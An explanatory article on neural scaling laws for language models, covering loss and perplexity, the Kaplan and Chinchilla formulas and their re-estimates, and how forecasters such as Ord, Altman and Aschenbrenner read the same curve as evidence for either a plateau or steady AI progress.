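# How the same scaling curve supports opposite forecasts of AI progress

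## What the loss curve shows

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this error is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. As developers use more compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), the loss falls along a smooth curve, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Researchers have followed this pattern across many orders of magnitude of compute since 2020.

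Forecasters who accept the curve draw opposite conclusions from it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls the scaling laws a proof of "poor but predictable scaling", because costs rise far faster than quality. Ord grants that progress over time has been impressive, but his complaint is about progress per dollar. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) takes the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as confirmation that the gains have not run out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, goes further and takes the same figures as a sign that progress is speeding up.

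### Next-token prediction and its error

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its numerical settings, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next.

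Raschka explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91. Their average, 2.84, is the cross-entropy loss on this sentence, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a better model gives "chocolate" 0.04 and the other words the same probabilities as before, the loss drops to 2.61.

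Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.84 corresponds to a perplexity of about 17, so the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The better model's perplexity is a little under 14. "Log-perplexity", the label on OpenAI's chart, is another name for the loss.

Prediction and compression are the same task in this setting. An ideal code uses few bits for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and many for those it rates as unlikely, so a loss of 2.84 nats corresponds to a compressed file of about 4.1 bits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), bases his case for the metric on this equivalence. In his view, most modern AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large body of data.

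Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss figures from different developers are hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the chocolate sentence, if a tokenizer cuts "chocolate" into two pieces whose joint probability is still 0.02, the same total surprise is spread over four tokens instead of three, and the loss falls from 2.84 to 2.13 even though the model predicts the text no better.

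No model can eliminate all of the loss. If exactly half of the people who write "I really like" continue with "chocolate" and the other half with "you", the best possible predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and still has a loss of 0.69 nats every time. The average of this unavoidable loss over real text is the text's entropy, also called the irreducible loss. Training can remove only the rest, the reducible loss.

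### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the curve its first classic formula. At OpenAI they trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that when compute goes to the best mix of model size and data, the loss follows

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the tokenizer. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, wherever on the curve one starts.

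Under this formula, the loss can fall toward zero, but the entropy of text makes that impossible. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, but they reasoned that the trend had to flatten eventually, and they looked for the point at which their own equations conflicted. Under their method of allocating compute, the dataset grows so slowly that the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than that much data could support. The two trends cross near 10^24 operations, at about 1.7 nats per token, though the compute estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher, a large DeepMind model from the next year, used more than half that much compute.

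The recipe behind the conflict did not last. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, so it should equal the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on a finite sample for a finite time. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

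Under the 2020 recipe, a tenfold increase in compute meant a model 5.5 times larger and a dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's use of a training schedule of the same length for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Researchers now call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

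The 2022 team's advice held up better than its coefficients. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their coefficients differed from the originals, which had two faults. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as one of the 2022 team's lead authors confirmed. The early stop explains why the original error bars were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. It also explains why the 2022 coefficients imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The new coefficients imply an optimum of about 20.

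### From two exponents to one

A forecaster usually wants loss as a function of compute alone. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so C ≈ 6ND. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) both set out what follows. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), and the only free choice is N. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives

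αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, then, the size penalty and the data penalty keep a fixed ratio to each other. It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, which is the equal-growth rule. Putting these values back into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate:

L = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α+β)

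The published exponents give κ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15. The table compares the 2022 fit, using its unrounded coefficients, with the 2024 re-estimate. The last four rows are calculated from the two formulas.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| κ (compute) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
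| Reducible loss left after a tenfold rise in compute | 70% | 66% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |
| Reducible loss of a model like Chinchilla | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The re-estimate supports both more optimistic and more pessimistic forecasts, because loss falls faster with compute but toward a higher floor. A model of Chinchilla's size therefore has about a third less loss left to remove. The two fits put that model's total loss within 0.06 of each other (1.92 and 1.97), but they differ much more on how much of it training could still remove, which is the quantity needed for a long-range forecast.

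Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 and Chinchilla's 0.155 differ mostly because only Chinchilla's formula separates out a floor, the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds exponents near 0.05 in nearly every study that fits a power law without a floor. Even the Chinchilla paper's curve gives 0.048 when fitted this way. The exponent is smaller because it describes the fall in total loss, including the floor. If the floor is 1.69 and the reducible loss is 1.00, a tenfold rise in compute lowers the total from 2.69 to 2.39, a fall of 11%, which matches Kaplan's 2020 formula. The next two tenfold rises lower it by only 9% and 7%, while Kaplan's formula still predicts 11% each time. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a short range of compute but diverge over a long one.

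Forecasters also use their own exponents. Lu derives κ = αβ/(α+β) but uses κ = 0.063 in his illustrative chart. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute would leave 86% of the reducible loss.

### What ten times the compute buys

In a hypothetical example, the reducible loss starts at 1.00, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.7.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Absolute gain | Proportional gain |
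|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 30% |

The absolute gain shrinks at every step, while the proportional gain stays the same. The decline is much steeper per unit of compute than it appears in the third column. The first 9 extra units reduce the loss by 0.30, the next 90 by 0.21, and the next 900 by 0.15, so the average reduction per unit falls by a factor of about 14 from each step to the next.

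The choice of axes determines which of these facts a reader notices. On linear axes, the first tenfold rise in compute takes up less than 1% of the chart's width but accounts for nearly half of the total drop in loss. The line plunges and then runs almost flat, so a casual viewer would think progress had stopped. On a semi-log chart, with compute on a logarithmic axis and loss on a linear one, every tenfold rise has the same width and the line falls gently, by 0.30, then 0.21, then 0.15.

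When both axes are logarithmic and the vertical one shows reducible loss, the line is straight. Subtracting the floor E from the loss L and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log K − κ log C, a line with slope −κ (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Such a chart looks like steady progress without end. If the vertical axis shows total loss instead, the line flattens toward the floor. This is one reason *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that fitting a power law is not in general the same as drawing a straight line through a log-log plot.

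Forethought notes that the axes of the 2020 charts were cut so that the line runs from corner to corner, which makes its slope on the page uninformative. The axis values show that compute spans many orders of magnitude, while loss covers about half of one. Ord's bleak reading of the 0.050 exponent starts from this difference.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People who argue about the curve use "diminishing returns" for three different claims, and they often cite evidence for one as support for another.

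The best-supported claim is that each additional unit of compute reduces loss by less than the unit before it. Any power law of this kind has that property by construction, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their laws imply diminishing returns with scale. Lu describes this as a rising burden. The compute needed to reach a target loss L grows as (L − E)^(−1/κ), where E is the loss floor. With κ near 0.155, that is between the sixth and seventh power of the inverse distance to the floor. The curve relates loss to compute and contains no dates, so it cannot show progress slowing down.

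Whether gains shrink from year to year also depends on how fast compute grows, or more precisely effective compute, which counts better algorithms and data as if they were extra operations. If effective compute rose tenfold every year, the rows of the table above would represent successive years. The reducible loss would fall by 30% annually, and the absolute gains would still shrink. Holding the absolute gain at 0.30 would require multiplying compute by nearly 40 in the second year and by roughly 8,000 in the third. If compute grows fast enough, however, yearly gains can rise for a while even though each added operation lowers the loss by less. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This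 is strong evidence against smaller gains per year at OpenAI in 2026. It does not show how much each operation lowered the loss, because the chart plots loss against dates. Raschka asks for the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would show this.

Another claim is that a new model did worse than the fitted curve predicted. This is different from a claim of lower returns per unit of compute, since returns can fall sharply even when a model lands exactly on the curve. Predictions from fitted curves have a mixed record. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes how OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that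 the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target run widens.

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in 2022, when the small and large models in their data suggested slightly different trends, but they left the curvature out of their formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, valid for the regime that produced it. When a model does worse than the curve predicts, the training run may have gone wrong or the curve may have been extrapolated too far, and the result alone isn't enough to determine which.

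### The premises between loss and a forecast

The curve relates compute to loss, but almost nobody wants a forecast of loss for its own sake. To predict the future of AI from the curve, a forecaster has to make several further inferences, each of which depends on a premise that is not in the formula.

Loss will keep falling along the curve only if compute, data and better algorithms keep arriving and the exponent holds at scales where nobody has yet trained a model. Two people who agree on the figure of 30% per tenfold rise will still disagree about 2030 if one expects three more tenfold rises by then and the other expects one.

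The loss curve does not directly show how well a model will do on real tasks or on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers would have to check whether lower loss brings better performance on language tasks, and that a smooth curve might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, has since complicated the link between loss and performance. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, says that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A model can therefore get much better at writing code through reinforcement learning while its pretraining loss stays the same.

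The link from capability to research speed depends on the premise that better models help produce the next ones. Forethought raises the possibility that scaling, even if inefficient, could produce AI systems that find algorithmic improvements themselves. If they do, the growth of effective compute depends partly on how far along the curve AI already is, and a forecast that treats inputs as given will be too low.

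Economic value may not follow the shape of the loss curve either. Although Forethought is pessimistic about returns per unit of compute, it allows that financial returns could rise faster than in proportion to technical quality. A developer could then spend exponentially more for each gain and still profit. The formula is equally consistent with the opposite case, in which a market might pay little for the next 0.15 nats.

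The last inference is from loss to risk, and by late 2026 developers had begun to base proposals on it. Pachocki proposes using loss to inform shared safety standards. These would include common limits on loss, which each developer would cross only after reaching set milestones in understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit works only if a given loss corresponds to a roughly known level of danger. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and published Anthropic's curve in reply, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

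## The case for a plateau

Forecasters who expect AI progress to level off base their argument on the resources needed for the next improvement. Toby Ord sets out this argument most clearly in his essay for Forethought, although he does not predict a plateau.

### Ord's twentieth power

Ord begins by inverting the loss. Because a lower loss is better, rates of improvement are hard to picture, so he defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. Halving the loss then doubles the accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls as compute to the power −0.050, so accuracy, a, rises as compute to the power 0.050, or one twentieth. Solving for compute gives

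C = k·a^20

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. Ord reads the same figure off the axes of the 2020 chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. The corresponding powers are 11 for data and 13 for model size.

Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a polynomial, and a^20 is a polynomial. But the exponents they see in practice are rarely above 3, and Ord thinks few of them would call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grew as the 20th power.

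In his account, better algorithms don't change this. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, which together raise effective compute about twelvefold a year. Better algorithms lower k but leave the exponent at 20. They reduce the compute needed for every level of accuracy by the same factor, so the next doubling still takes a million times as much compute as the current level. At twelvefold a year, a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would take more than twelve years.

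Ord attributes the rapid progress so far to how much room developers had to increase spending. When the scaling laws appeared, the largest experiments in academic computer science were tiny compared with what a company could pay for. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Developers can use up that room only once. At constant prices and with the same algorithms, a run with a million times the compute of a $100 million run would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. This argument for a plateau works even if the scaling law holds perfectly.

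### A forecast of slower progress

Ord calls the scaling poor but predictable, and he does not forecast a plateau outright. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, held on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, he said he was generally neutral on whether the scaling laws would continue to hold. But he thought that adding more chips to get more useful systems was losing effectiveness for pretraining and would soon do so for reinforcement learning and for inference scaling, which means spending more compute each time a model answers. All of these gains depend on exponentially growing inputs, so they can last only for a limited time.

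Ord also allowed that new ways of using compute might keep arriving. The long-run trend would then be a series of stacked S-curves, which is how he describes Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Overall, he estimated that the boost from scaling, which has driven much of AI progress since 2020, would halve. Another participant asked whether it would halve again with each generation of models. Ord replied that the pattern was hard to describe, and that he meant scaling would be "maybe half as big a deal" as before.

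He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster than in earlier years, which counts against his 2026 forecast, at least in pretraining. It is too early to judge his 2027 forecast.

Ord's dates for AI as a whole are very uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he gave the interviewer Robert Wiblin the same median and said he could not rule out such a system within nine months.

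### Total loss or reducible loss

The 20th-power figure depends on what counts as error. Ord takes the reciprocal of the total loss, and the 2020 formula has no floor. Counting only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, and using the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 gives a power of 1/0.155, or about 6.5. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 90 times the compute, so the hypothetical $100 million run would have to grow to $9 billion rather than $100 trillion.

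A formula with a floor also fits the data better. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests this on six models from the Pythia series, a family of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

A floor on loss limits how far Ord's accuracy measure can rise. Under the 2022 fit, Chinchilla's total loss is 1.92 and a perfect predictor's is 1.69, so the perfect predictor would be only 14% more "accurate", and no amount of compute could double Chinchilla's accuracy. Ord noticed that the Chinchilla paper's curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and he concluded that its scaling is even worse than a power law. He is right about total loss. At Chinchilla's position on the 2022 curve, compute rises with more than the 50th power of his accuracy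 measure. Subtracting the floor leaves the reducible loss, and compute there rises with only the 6.5th power of its reciprocal.

Neither power measures how much more able the model becomes. A 70-fold increase in compute, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, lowers total loss by 19% under the 2020 formula and removes 48% of the reducible loss under the Chinchilla exponents. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that such steps barely moved the loss, yet GPT-3 felt "worlds away" from GPT-2. He granted that the loss may be "a bad measure". If small changes in total loss came with large gains in ability before, the compute needed to halve the total loss is a poor guide to the compute needed for the next comparable gain in ability.

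Reducible loss is arguably a better measure of ability, provided one counts proportional falls. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose an answer needs T correct tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss. The chance that the whole answer is right is e^(−LT), so when errors are rare the failure rate is about LT. Halving the reducible loss then halves the failure rate, however low it already is. On this account, ability is best measured by the number of times the error has halved, which grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. The argument assumes that errors are independent from token to token, and real errors are not. But the paper also cites an index that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, which rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

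Some direct measures of ability show diminishing returns. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the size of problem a model can solve grows less than proportionally with its number of parameters. Such growth has no ceiling, unlike a score on a fixed exam. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits scores on the exam MMLU-Pro with a curve that flattens near 95%.

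Ord's claim that algorithms change only the constant is also open to dispute. Fogelson and colleagues cite work from their own group at MIT which found that much algorithmic progress raises the exponent, and so helps large models more than small ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the floor and the slope. Even a modest rise in the exponent, from 0.155 to 0.20, would reduce the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss from about 90-fold to 32-fold.

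### Small exponents and the "wall"

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) make a harsher case by comparing language models with scientific simulations. In the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which scientists already consider computationally demanding. With the 2020 exponent for compute, reducing a language model's loss tenfold would take 10^20 times the compute.

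Coveney and Succi also suggest that the property that lets a model learn makes its errors shrink slowly. The layers of a neural network can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that do not, and they argue that the power to learn depends on this. Such outputs often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. Estimating anything accurately from them takes far more data than from a bell curve.

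This mechanism does not hold up as an explanation of the scaling laws. Coveney and Succi derive no exponent from it. They show that a network can reshape a distribution, but not that fat tails set the rate at which loss falls, and they concede that the functions most current models use seem to protect large signals from long tails. The figure of 10^20 is for an impossible improvement, because a tenfold cut in total loss would take any current model far below the floor. They also did not find a wall, which they define as a point beyond which more resources make the results worse, and they describe scaling as "wall-free, for now".

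Succi, Coveney and Hansen answer the objection about the floor, which they call the pedestal, in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026). They calculate the effective exponent, which measures how steeply total loss falls at each scale, and find that even a small pedestal lowers it from about 1/3 to below 0.1 well before the scale of today's largest models. The algebra is sound, but the small exponent again describes total loss, which includes the floor.

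Their other argument would support Ord if it worked, because it makes the exponent a property of the data that better algorithms could not change. Suppose describing the data takes d independent coordinates. Dividing a d-dimensional unit cube into small cubes of side s gives N = s^(−d) small cubes. If a model approximates a smooth function with a linear piece in each small cube, its squared error shrinks as s^4, and therefore as N^(−4/d). Succi and colleagues put d at about 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. But the error in this derivation is the distance from a perfect fit, so it corresponds to the reducible loss. The Chinchilla exponent for how that loss falls with model size is 0.34, which would put d at about 12.

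### Cheap models and expensive ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use diminishing returns to forecast that cheap models will converge on expensive ones. They imagine two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. One keeps that budget for good, while the other multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which are worth a further factor of 2.8. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the cheap model and 14-fold for the expensive one. Their loss curve is the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute:

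L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The table applies this formula to both developers.

| Years | Reducible loss, cheap model | Reducible loss, expensive model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks toward zero, even though the expensive model's compute advantage keeps multiplying. With the 2020 exponent, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also ask how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts it better. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after 20 years, which is still only a couple of paragraphs.

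Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. They compared the best MMLU-Pro score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best score overall, and found that the gap had narrowed quickly. But these prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall much faster than the cost of training one. A cheap model may also score well because developers trained it on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. When they instead grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the data were inconclusive, and if anything the gap was constant or growing. They also limit their forecast to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, and say they are uncertain about reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns.

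Convergence means that cheaper models get closer to the best ones. It can happen while both improve, so it does not require a plateau, in which the best models stop improving. The forecast of Gundlach and colleagues relies on continued progress, because the cheap model catches up only through the gains in hardware and algorithms that it shares with the leader. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. Cheap chess programs have therefore caught up with the strongest ones at beating humans, whether or not the strongest are still improving.

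Whether the gap closes depends on the measure, as the last two columns of the table suggest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose co-authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, generalises their result. It proves that if two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, their gap vanishes in the long run on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure that has no upper limit and grows fairly regularly, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a trend METR published for the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. From that one trend, they project that the gap in success rates on four-minute tasks will close while the gap in time horizon keeps widening.

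### What a plateau requires

The growing inputs needed for each gain lead to a plateau only with further premises. One is that inputs cannot keep multiplying. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists the assumption that inputs will keep scaling at the same rate among forecasters' errors. But even if compute stopped growing, progress would continue as long as algorithms kept improving. At Ord's rate of twelvefold combined growth a year in compute and algorithmic efficiency, the Chinchilla exponent implies that the reducible loss falls by 32% annually. If compute froze and algorithms still improved threefold a year, it would fall by 16%. That slowdown would be severe, and perhaps worse in practice, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

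The other premise is that ability tracks absolute falls in loss, in which case progress levels off even when inputs keep growing exponentially. Under the 2022 fit, a model at Chinchilla's level has 0.23 nats of reducible loss left. At twelvefold annual growth, loss would fall by 0.07 nats in the first year, 0.05 in the second, 0.03 in the third, and only another 0.07 in all later years combined. If ability tracks proportional falls instead, each year brings the same gain.

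Gundlach and colleagues make the weaker assumption that most capabilities rise steadily as loss falls. That is plausible, but it does not imply a plateau, because an ability can rise without limit while the loss approaches its floor. For example, an ability measured by the number of times the error has halved would keep rising.

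## The case for steady progress

Forecasters who expect steady progress accept that each gain takes more resources than the last. They argue that researchers knew this all along, and that a gain should be measured as a share of the remaining error.

### Returns that always diminished

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued on the economics site Econlib that language models faced severe diminishing returns to more data. By analogy, he doubted that a person who had fully absorbed ten good economics books would learn even twice as much from another 100. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI scaling, replied in the comments that Sumner was right but that people in AI already knew this. He wrote that returns had diminished from the start, and that researchers had measured this extensively and used the resulting power laws to design their models.

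The Chinchilla formula comes close to Sumner's guess. Going from 10 books to 110 multiplies the data by 11, which, using the formula's 2022 exponent, halves the part of the loss due to limited data. This is only an illustration, since nobody fitted the formula to so few books.

Branwen would consider only a result worse than the fitted curve to be news, and the summary of his blog entry *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* defines "diminishing returns" as such a result. Rumours about new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic interested him in 2024 because they hinted at a shortfall of this kind, but they were too vague to show where it had occurred. A training run might have failed. Developers might have used only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had each used about a hundred times their predecessor's, in which case modest gains would be unsurprising. The models might predict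 text as well as expected but do no better on benchmarks, or do better on benchmarks but seem no more useful to users. In the last two cases the scaling law would hold, but the premises connecting loss to ability or to value would fail.

Branwen's argument refutes anyone who presents diminishing returns as a new discovery. It is much weaker against Toby Ord, who derives his 20th-power relationship from the same published laws, because developers still have to pay the cost even if everyone expected it.

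### Counting in proportions

Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor every year, so that C = C₀·e^(gt), where t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. Putting this into the scaling law gives

L(t) − E = (L₀ − E)·e^(−κgt)

where L₀ is the loss at the start. The reducible loss decays like a radioactive substance, with a fixed half-life of ln 2/(κg). At the twelvefold annual growth that Ord cites, and with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, the half-life is about 1.8 years. The tenth year removes the same share of the remaining error as the first.

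People often judge a drop in errors by its proportion. If an airline cuts its accident rate from four per million flights to two, and later to one, it has halved the risk twice, and many passengers would call the two improvements equal. But the second cut prevents half as many accidents per million flights as the first, so someone who cares about the number of accidents will see diminishing returns in the same record.

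### Altman's first two observations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the steady reading its best-known form in *Three Observations* (2025). A model's intelligence, he wrote, "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The main resources are training compute, data and inference compute. In symbols,

I ≈ a·log₁₀ R + b

where I is intelligence, R is resources, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, a. Altman added that developers can apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting continuous, predictable gains.

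He did not define the scale on which he measures intelligence. The scaling laws he cites relate resources to loss, so he is making a further assumption when he says that intelligence grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. The table shows how much the choice of scale matters by scoring the same models in three ways. It uses the earlier hypothetical example, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.7.

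| Compute | Reducible loss | Loss removed so far | Times the loss has halved | Reciprocal of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.54 | 2.9 |

If intelligence is measured as the loss removed so far, it levels off below 1.00. If it is measured as the number of times the loss has halved, it rises by 0.51 at every step, as Altman's formula requires. If it is measured as the reciprocal of the loss, it rises by more at each step. All three measures use the same loss figures, so we cannot use those figures to decide which measure is right. The evidence has to come from what models can do, such as the benchmark index by Ho and colleagues, which rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute.

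Altman's formula also puts several resources into a single quantity without explaining how to combine them. In the Chinchilla formula, these resources are not freely interchangeable. Making the model larger without adding data leaves the data penalty unchanged, no matter how large the model gets.

Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he cites a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reported a much smaller fall between the same two models in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He put it at sixfold for text the model reads and fourfold for text it writes. Altman may have meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller and far cheaper model released in July 2024. Even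 Aschenbrenner's figures show faster change than Moore's law, which Altman gives as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year.

A falling price for existing AI abilities doesn't mean that new ones are arriving. It supports the case for steady progress if the same savings apply to training, because a fixed budget then buys more effective compute every year. But prices can also fall because a developer has distilled a large model into a small one or accepted a lower profit.

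### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner turned the steady reading into a forecasting method, "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). He estimated that training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or threefold, and that better algorithms contributed a similar amount. He then compared the four years before GPT-4 with the years up to the end of 2027.

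| Growth in orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

A third driver, which he called "unhobbling", covers methods that get more out of an existing model, such as training on human ratings, letting the model reason step by step, and giving it tools. He could not put these on the same scale but thought their effect was roughly as large as that of the growth in compute.

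He made the forecast by analogy. GPT-2 had reminded him of a preschooler and GPT-4 of a smart high-school student, so he reasoned that a second jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Under the Chinchilla exponent, increasing compute by five orders of magnitude removes 83% of the reducible loss, whatever the starting point. A second increase of the same size removes 83% of what remains, so it lowers the loss by only a sixth as much as the first. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on that smaller drop adding at least as much ability as the first.

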